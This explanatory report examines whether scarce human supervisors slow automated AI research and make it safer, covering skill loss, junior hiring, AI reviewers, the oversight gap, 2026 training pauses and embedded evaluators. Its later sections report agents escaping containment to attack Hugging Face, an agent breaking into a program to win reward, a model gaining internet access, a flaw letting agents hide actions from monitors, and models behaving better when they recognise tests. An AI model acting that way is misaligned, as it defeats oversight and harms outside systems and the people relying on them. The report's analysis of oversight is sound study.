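The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well as those without AI, and were slightly faster. People can therefore use AI help and still learn. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious or capable programmers may have chosen ways that worked better.

The study covered only an hour's work with one library, so its results may not hold over a career. Participants received a flat fee and had no reason to remember Trio the next day. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because they require less participation than a chat assistant. The effect doesn't seem confined to beginners. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, and people without AI did better at every level of experience. This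 matters in a laboratory, where even experts have to keep learning new systems.

In the pilot studies, 35% of the participants from one recruitment site who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter instructions. A laboratory that wanted its staff to practise without AI would probably have to enforce the restriction.

Other research broadly supports the finding. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice linked to AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not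 among those on the rosters of two elite contests.

The proposed explanation is that people qualify for those contests by passing tests that prohibit AI, and these tests select the AI users who kept learning. A laboratory could select its recruits the same way, which would help it find good future supervisors but would not increase their number.

Nobody yet knows whether AI is reducing expertise across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, and provide little evidence about whether anyone is acquiring new ones. A laboratory's output could therefore rise for several years while the number of people able to replace its senior staff shrank.

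### Are employers still training beginners?

Future supervisors also need a first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

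The cause of the decline in junior hiring is disputed. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In separate estimates, a large difference in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they estimated the two effects together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing gives them some support, because junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

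Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap remains after they control for remote work, and that it widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026. But the gap shrinks when they control for education and is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and they do not claim that AI caused it. The two studies also measure different things: the number of young people employed and the junior share of new hires. Remote work probably better explains how the decline began, and AI may have more to do with why it has continued, but neither study settles this.

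The size of the decline in entry-level hiring matters more for the supply of supervisors than its cause. Fortune (2026), citing Lambert and Schindler's research, reports that entry-level hires have fallen by 14 to 29%, depending on the country. Beginners may also be losing informal ways to learn, such as discussing their code with the developers who review it. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, a 2025 working paper found that AI can lead open-source developers to spend more time writing code and less time managing their projects, which includes reviewing contributions.

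A shortage of experienced engineers would take years to affect the leading laboratories. Someone who fails to get a first job in 2026 would otherwise have become an experienced engineer by the early 2030s, and even then the laboratories can outbid most other employers for the engineers who remain. If AI research is largely automated before then, the shortage may come too late to slow it.

### How much work can one researcher direct?

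A laboratory could also give each supervisor more to direct. The fan-out formula sets a firm limit on the number of agents one person can handle. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, assumes no such limit. In his model, a research leader divides a fixed amount of attention among projects, and the output of each project is

output = E^β × (C × t)^(1 − β)

Here E is the amount of execution, such as coding or running experiments, C is the quality of the leader's judgement, and t is the leader's attention. If the leader spreads attention sensibly, doubling total execution always raises output by a factor of 2^β.

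AI makes execution cheaper, so the leader takes on more of it, but AI also does work that team members used to do. The table uses Fourie's formulas to show results for a team whose tasks AI could eventually take over completely, relative to a team without AI. It uses his benchmark values, in which β is 0.6 and an AI system costs a tenth as much as a person for the same task.

| Share of execution automated | Work directed | Human team members | Output |
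|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 92.6% | 88 | 6.5 | 15 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 | 32 |

Automation enlarges the team at first, because the leader takes on much more work. The team is largest when AI does 92.6% of the execution, and then shrinks until the leader works alone. By then the leader directs 316 times as much work but gets only 32 times the output, because each piece of work receives very little attention.

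These gains depend on a little attention still being useful when it is spread over a great deal of work. The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between attention and execution. With the same weights and the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, unlimited execution would raise the leader's output by only about 36%. How much one researcher can usefully direct therefore depends mostly on that elasticity, and Fourie's data don't yet help to estimate it. He followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints up to December 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors.

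Fourie thinks it was too early to see one. In a survey of quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20% used coding agents regularly. His central forecast is that teams in the most easily automated fields will be largest around 2028, if researchers eventually adopt AI fully.

He also raises a new version of Bainbridge's problem. If junior researchers learn judgement by carrying out the work, automating that work could reduce the supply of future leaders. The last row of the table describes one very productive person with nobody to train.

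### When is checking cheaper than doing?

Unlike people, AI reviewers don't take years to train, and a laboratory can run as many as its computers allow. They save the most effort where there is a quick and reliable way to recognise a right answer.

Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that every step follows from the rules. Finding a proof can take months, but checking it needs only computer time, and nobody has to trust the author. Fourie cites an AI system that produced a Lean proof resolving the open Erdős problem 728 in January 2026. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, because the program checks only that the proof proves the statement as written. Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

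Software tests are weaker because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include, as the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro showed. Trial training runs can test research ideas, but they cost more and are less reliable. Judgements such as whether a research direction is worth a year's work are the hardest to check, because no test can settle them in advance. A reviewer needs about as much understanding as the person who made the proposal, so checking saves little effort.

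In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with formal proofs, so a reader who has checked the statement can accept the reasoning. OpenAI cautions that results without a formal proof could contain errors, so someone has to follow the argument in those manuscripts. If 200 manuscripts had no formal proof and each took a specialist two weeks, checking them would take about eight working years. A formal proof also doesn't show which results other mathematicians should care about.

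Research on AI itself falls between these extremes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on automated alignment researchers, agents that work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents worked on ten target failures, and Anthropic compared them with 28 human researchers on seven of the ten, though it does not treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents. Such comparisons are hard to make fair because people and agents seldom get the same time and resources, and they did not in Anthropic's April project. Setting a fixed target and a measure of success also settles much of the judgement before the agents start, so these projects are better evidence of how well agents search for solutions than of whether they could supervise research.

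### Would an AI reviewer repeat the author's mistakes?

Several reviewers are better than one only if they miss different things. A model that reviews its own code may repeat the misconceptions it had when writing it, and two models trained on similar data may share misconceptions. Suppose a single AI review misses 37% of faults. The table compares reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated with reviewers who all miss the same 10% of faults and each catch 70% of the rest.

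| Number of AI reviews | Faults missed, unrelated mistakes | Faults missed, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10% |

After one review, reviewers with shared blind spots miss as many faults as reviewers without them. After five, they miss about 15 times as many, and further reviews cannot bring the share of missed faults below 10%. A laboratory that judged its reviewers by how often they agreed would be badly misled, because reviewers who all missed the same fault would count as agreeing.

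The problem should be worst when a model reviews its own work. The model corrects the mistakes it detects as it works, so those that remain are disproportionately ones it can't detect. A second look by the same model can still catch slips, such as a forgotten edge case, particularly if it starts afresh with different instructions.

People and AI systems seem to miss partly different problems. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught some bugs that human engineers let through. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers flagged inadequate tests more often than the agent-assisted review did. Using both should therefore catch more problems than adding another reviewer of the same kind. This is a reason to keep some human review even if AI reviewers become better on average.

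A laboratory can measure shared errors to some extent by planting known faults and counting how many get past every reviewer. It can also use models from different developers as reviewers. Neither method would reveal a mistake that the whole field makes, since nobody would know to plant it.

### Is a model limited by what its human teachers can tell it?

Most AI reviewers have learned partly from human judgements of what is good. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that this permanently limits them, because a model trained only on human signals will always fall short of the best possible performance by some fixed amount, however large the model or its training data.

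His main theorem makes three assumptions, along with some technical conditions:

- Everything the model learns about the right answers comes through people, whether as ratings, demonstrations or written text.
- Training works perfectly, so that the model ends up fitting the human signals as well as any model of its kind could.
- The models that fit the human signals best are not the best by the true standard, and they fall short by at least some amount γ, which is greater than zero.

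Perfect training produces a model that best fits the human signals, and by the third assumption, any such model falls short by at least γ. More data or computing power can't help, because the training has already succeeded. The theorem is valid but adds little to the third assumption, which already includes essentially the same gap.

Other versions in the paper better explain where a gap might come from. A model can't learn more about the right answers from human ratings than those ratings contain. Suppose raters give the same score to two answers whose true values are 0.6 and 1. A model trained only on the ratings has to give both answers the same estimate, which must be wrong by 0.2 or more for at least one of them.

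Human error doesn't always create such a gap. Rodriguez Dominguez lists random noise in ratings among the gap's sources, but in many settings random mistakes cancel out when there are enough ratings, so a model can become more accurate than any of the individuals who taught it. One of his theorems also seems too strong, because it implies that human bias reduces performance whenever it favours some ways of answering over others. If people overrate good answers, and the best answer most of all, the best answer still wins and the bias doesn't reduce performance.

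He acknowledges that outside signals can get a model past the bound. The first assumption fails as soon as the model can run a program, look up a fact or see the result of an experiment. A signal that adds information missing from people's judgements can lower the minimum error, and one that fully determines the right answer lowers it to zero. In his account, judgements from another AI model are less useful because they mainly reduce noise and add no fundamentally new information. An AI reviewer that has only learned to imitate human reviewers would therefore have the same limits as they do, while one that can run the code might not.

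The experiments add little to the mathematics. In one, a system had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from a pair. It was right 70% of the time when it used a stand-in for human preferences, and 98% of the time when it gave equal weight to a check against the known answer. The theory predicts this improvement, but so would almost any theory, since the system could see the answer. On real human preference data, every version of the system, with or without the extra signal, did worse than guessing, choosing correctly less than half the time.

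For AI research, the important question is how much time and computing power an outside signal takes. A timer can show that new code runs faster, which is why agents can improve training code with so little human judgement. An experiment can also show whether an idea works in a very large model, but it may take weeks on thousands of chips. A laboratory can therefore replace some human judgement with experiments, but doing so makes computing power scarcer. When the question is how people want an AI system to behave, human judgement is much closer to being the standard itself, and there may be no outside test.

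### Who checks the reviewers?

AI reviewers have already taken over a good deal of reading, as at the company that doubled its pull requests. Whether this reduces human work or only shifts it to checking the reviewers depends on how much effort it takes to verify that they are reliable.

A laboratory could have people carefully re-examine a random sample of the changes that AI reviewers approve. For example, if AI reviewers approved 100,000 changes a year and a careful human review took half an hour, people would need 50,000 hours to review them all. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 approved changes contain a serious fault, they would have to examine about 3,000 and find no serious faults. That would take 1,500 hours, so AI review would save 97% of the human labour.

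The required sample depends on the error rate the laboratory will accept, and hardly at all on the number of changes. If the laboratory made a million changes a year, the same 3,000 reviews would still support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 changes has a serious fault. But that rate would now allow up to 1,000 serious faults a year instead of 100. To keep the limit at 100, the laboratory would need to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 reviews that find no serious fault, and 15,000 hours. Human hours would again grow in proportion to the number of changes, though from a much lower level.

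AI review saves human hours if a laboratory can tolerate more faults as it does more work, for example because most faults are easy to undo. If the laboratory has to keep the total number of faults down, people spend some of those hours checking the AI reviewers instead. New models add to this checking, since an audit of one reviewer may not apply to its successor. Formal proofs and other strong outside checks reduce it, because they let the laboratory trust an individual result without knowing how reliable the reviewer is.

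The remaining hours of human review also require more skill. An auditor has to find rare faults in work that an AI system has already approved, and finding none means little if the auditor couldn't have recognised one. Auditors with this skill become harder to train as agents take over routine work, because newcomers no longer get practice from writing code. A laboratory could give newcomers practice by pairing them with experts for its 1,500 hours of careful review.

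## Does dependence on human supervisors make AI development safer?

Dependence on human supervisors makes AI development safer when work can't proceed until they have reviewed it. A shortage of supervisors doesn't guarantee this, because a laboratory that can't review everything its agents produce may either hold the rest back or let it through unread.

### How a shortage of supervisors could help

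Slower progress leaves more time to find and fix faults. Suppose specialists need two months to test a new model carefully. If a laboratory builds a model every six months, they have four months left for repairs. If AI cuts the interval to one month, the next model arrives before they finish testing the last one, and it may have the same faults.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument in a September 2026 essay. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if developers spend that time on alignment and other safety work.

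People who have to correct agents also see some of what the agents do. A researcher who steps in every hour may notice something odd that no automatic test checks for. This oversight would be lost if agents no longer needed correction, though automation could make up for part of it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive records of their work, and that a laboratory can monitor agents continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept.

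A developer that needs its staff has to listen to them, because they can refuse work, resign or warn outsiders. Chan and colleagues worry that if automation leaves radically fewer researchers, a handful of people could make dangerous decisions with few checks. In 2026, two Anthropic employees, Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton, left and publicly criticised the industry's approach to safety in the weeks before Amodei's essay. The timing suggests they may have influenced him, but doesn't prove it.

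But employers can push back. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them attribute their dismissal to how they communicated with outside safety evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up.

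### How laboratories get round the bottleneck

A shortage of supervisors makes each hour of their time more valuable, so managers have a strong reason to spend less of it on safety.

Developers can shorten safety reviews. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving some safety testers less than a week with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing nearly final models. Automation may explain part of the cut in testing time, but one tester called the cut reckless.

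Managers can also move experts from safety to capability work, where their time adds more to output. Chan and colleagues note that even without such transfers, researchers may use the time that agents save them to advance capabilities, which increases the need for oversight.

Reviews may also become a formality. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites research on other kinds of automation in which people checked less carefully after early results were right, and adds that false alarms can also make people complacent. At the company that doubled its pull requests, reviewers approved about half of them without a comment.

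The risk can grow faster than output. For example, if agents submit 1,000 changes a week and 2% contain a serious fault, there are 20 faults to catch. If people have time to review only half of the changes and catch 80% of the faults in those, they catch 8 and the other 12 get through.

The agents' output then doubles while review hours stay the same, so people review only a quarter of the changes. They still catch 8 faults, but 32 get through, 2.7 times as many as before. To bring that number back to 12, the agents' fault rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.75%. If software directed reviewers to the riskiest quarter of the changes, and that quarter contained three-quarters of the faults, 16 would get through.

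The laboratory could instead require people to review half of the changes it uses. It would then use only 1,000 changes a week, and the number of faults getting through would stay at 12. The shortage of reviewers is the same in both cases, so only the rule keeps the number of faults from rising.

### What is the oversight gap?

Chan and colleagues distinguish three quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight AI research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide that oversight, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much oversight takes place. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

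In the illustration, demand doubles while capacity and oversight achieved stay the same, so the gap widens. A gap can also open when capacity is ample, if an organisation skips oversight to save money or through negligence. AI can affect all three quantities. Better monitoring tools raise capacity, while faster research raises demand because there is more to review and each decision may have larger consequences.

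These quantities have no common unit, so nobody can yet quantify the gap. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI research, ten of which relate to oversight. Some appear twice below because they provide evidence about more than one quantity.

| Quantity | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Capacity | How often safeguards catch an AI system told to sabotage research; staff views on how much AI helps with oversight; number and seniority of researchers |
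| Oversight achieved | Time researchers spend on oversight; how closely people supervise AI's part in high-stakes decisions; defects in AI-made work at each level of review; number of researchers |
| Demand | Tests for misaligned behaviour; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research; actions AI may take without approval; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; defects in AI-made work; whether people working with AI outperform AI alone |

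The other four metrics track the extent of automation and the pace of progress. They are AI's scores on research tasks, improvements in compute efficiency, how laboratories divide their compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute.

Counting defects at each level of review comes closest to measuring the gap, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take companies the most effort. The results could also mislead. If people review the riskiest changes most carefully, those changes may still contain the most defects, which would make careful review look useless. A laboratory could avoid this by randomly choosing which changes get a closer review.

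Records of AI permissions and how researchers spend their time would be easier to collect. The paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures, such as those on attempted subversion.

### When did people notice the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, agents taking an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

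The agents didn't need anyone's approval to continue, so OpenAI's dependence on people elsewhere in its research didn't slow them. People still had several chances to intervene. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
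|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage led to a security investigation | Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, then resumed testing |
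| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, about six weeks after OpenAI's first warning. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack a week after the peak.

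OpenAI had the means to notice sooner. It already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning on many large training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

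In Chan and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had much more oversight capacity than it used. Hiring more experts to read code would probably have helped less than running the existing monitors everywhere and giving somebody a clear duty to stop the test. The staff who investigated on 27 June had found the message board, but they did not understand what it meant or have a rule that made stopping the default.

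OpenAI has since introduced such a rule. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A slow human decision now stops the agents instead of letting them continue. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically, which would give machines some of the authority to stop work.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory would do about 17% less of the monitored work. Computing power can thus replace some of the scarce human attention, though people still have to respond to the alerts.

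### What if AI no longer needs supervisors?

Most human supervision today is a technical bottleneck that exists only because agents still need correcting. When they no longer do, the supervision disappears, along with any safety it provided.

A required bottleneck is a rule that work may not proceed until somebody approves it. Such a rule can stay in force however much the models improve, and a permanent requirement for human checking would also limit self-sustaining acceleration. But the rule holds up more research as AI improves. If AI makes research twice as fast, a month's wait for approval delays work that would have taken two months at the old pace. People are therefore most tempted to drop the rule when research is moving fastest.

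A technical bottleneck also focuses people on whether the work is useful, and useful work can be unsafe. In one OpenAI training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original and copied it. The automatic scoring gave it a high reward, and a supervisor who looked only at the result would also have been pleased.

### How much did the 2026 pauses slow development?

OpenAI paused some training twice. Over the summer, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It moved staff to safety and security work and reported significant costs and delays to its research.

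In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI staff had teams of agents try to escape from restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

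OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume frontier AI training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

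Anthropic's delay came later and had a different cause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no incident prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from capability to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller-scale research continued, so the delay will set progress back by less than six weeks.

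These pauses are good evidence that people at the laboratories can still stop the work, but weaker evidence that pauses can provide much time. OpenAI's two pauses totaled less than four weeks and Anthropic's delay lasted at least six weeks, whereas Amodei hopes for a year or two.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has called for developers to make a safety case before they start a large training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

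Such a requirement would reverse the usual burden of proof, because the training run could not start until somebody had argued that it was safe. That argument would have to be made before the system existed. It could use evidence from smaller models, but much of it would have to rest on how well the laboratory could contain whatever the run produced.

The Hugging Face incident shows how a safety case could go wrong. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment its agents escaped from, and a safety case written in June would probably have cited those tests. The agents still got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Safety cases are therefore likely to work better if the developer also has to say what evidence would make it stop.

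### Can outside evaluators supply the missing supervision?

A developer that writes, judges and enforces its own safety case can easily be too lenient with itself. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may tell the researchers anything they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

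In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training has encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

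Evaluators' financial ties to the laboratories also matter. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

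The human evaluators are also scarce. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get larger, rotating teams and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic's busiest internal platform runs about 30,000 agents at once, which would be about 5,000 for each of the six METR researchers.

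Krell is right if the aim is to review all the work, but evaluators can learn a lot just by checking whether monitors cover every test and whether anyone followed up an alert. Those were the failures at OpenAI in July, and six people with full access might well have found them. The evaluators cannot stop a run, so their findings matter only if the company or a regulator acts on them.

### Would rivals follow?

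A laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither competed.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 responded to this problem. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they want governments to be able to "buy time" if AI starts improving itself faster than institutions can understand or control.

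The request is modest, and the letter would not slow AI development by itself. But it does address a real obstacle, since laboratories can't keep to a shared limit unless each can check that the others are complying. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. The letter doesn't specify who would decide when to slow down, or on what evidence.

An older and more specific proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, suggests that a developer should pause certain work whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told and would pause related work too. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that, under American competition law, courts could treat such agreements as deals between competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection.

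Sceptics doubt that rivals would keep to an agreement. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for new DNA technologies, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI companies' position is more like Boeing's.

The 2026 pauses weaken this objection, because the companies paused without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic's delay is the stronger evidence, since no incident forced it and the company announced it only 11 days after listing its shares. OpenAI had reason to pause whatever its competitors did, because its agents had broken into its own systems as well as other companies'. A company that accepts a six-week delay might still not accept a year-long one.

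Amodei now wants the rules written into law. His proposals of 30 November include risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use, compulsory audits, and embedded evaluators. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours, proposing instead flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Such limits would require an agreed measure of intelligence, which is hard to supply when it is difficult to measure the best models with existing tests.

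American law would not bind Chinese developers, but a slowdown at American laboratories would leave them less to follow. They learn from the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already proved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

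If, for example, American laboratories ran at half speed for a year while Chinese laboratories kept their full pace, the Chinese laboratories would gain six months and nearly close the gap. If their pace fell by a quarter because they had less to copy, they would gain only three months. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting what American laboratories can use would cut their lead but probably not eliminate it. That conclusion depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from following American laboratories, which is difficult to estimate from outside.

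### Can alignment research keep up?

Extra time makes AI safer only if safety research gets ahead of capability research in the meantime. Lermen argues that automation will tend to favour capability research because its results are easier to score. An agent can test whether new code runs faster or solves more problems. No comparable test shows that a model is honest or doesn't seek power, and researchers still disagree about what some of these properties mean.

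Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but measurements of its internal activity suggested that it had recognised the test in 29%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal for this recognition, misaligned behaviour rose modestly. A good score on an alignment test may therefore partly reflect the model's recognition that it is being tested.

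The contrast with capability research is smaller than Lermen suggests. He writes that a model can't fake high performance, but some models passed SWE-bench Pro by copying old solutions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already found a way to produce the answers they needed, and spent most of their effort trying to get the scoring system to accept them as legitimate. Faulty scores can mislead capability researchers too, although people usually notice that a product is weak once they use it.

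Lermen also calculates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A thousand people working full-time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. Supervisors don't need to read everything, but they would have to rely on AI systems to summarise it. Those systems would have to be trustworthy, which is one thing alignment research is supposed to establish.

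The main reply is that agents can also do safety research, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers have begun to do. Progress should be fastest where success is easy to check. OpenAI's agents could test the company's defences because it is easy to tell whether an agent has reached the internet. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. Good containment limits the damage a misaligned model can do, but it doesn't make the model aligned.

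Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how far alignment could fall behind capabilities. Suppose that dangerous capabilities and the alignment methods to match them each need 24 months of work at today's pace, and that agents do any easily checked work ten times as fast. If 80% of capability work is easy to check but only half of alignment work is, the capabilities would take about 7 months and the alignment methods about 13. The capabilities would arrive more than six months before the alignment methods, and a six-week delay would close only about a fifth of that gap.

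Moving more people to alignment work could help more. If doubling the number of researchers halved the time needed for hard-to-check alignment work, the total would fall to about 7 months, nearly the same as for capabilities. Anthropic's transfer of engineers is a step in that direction, though by Brooks's law it may slow the work at first.
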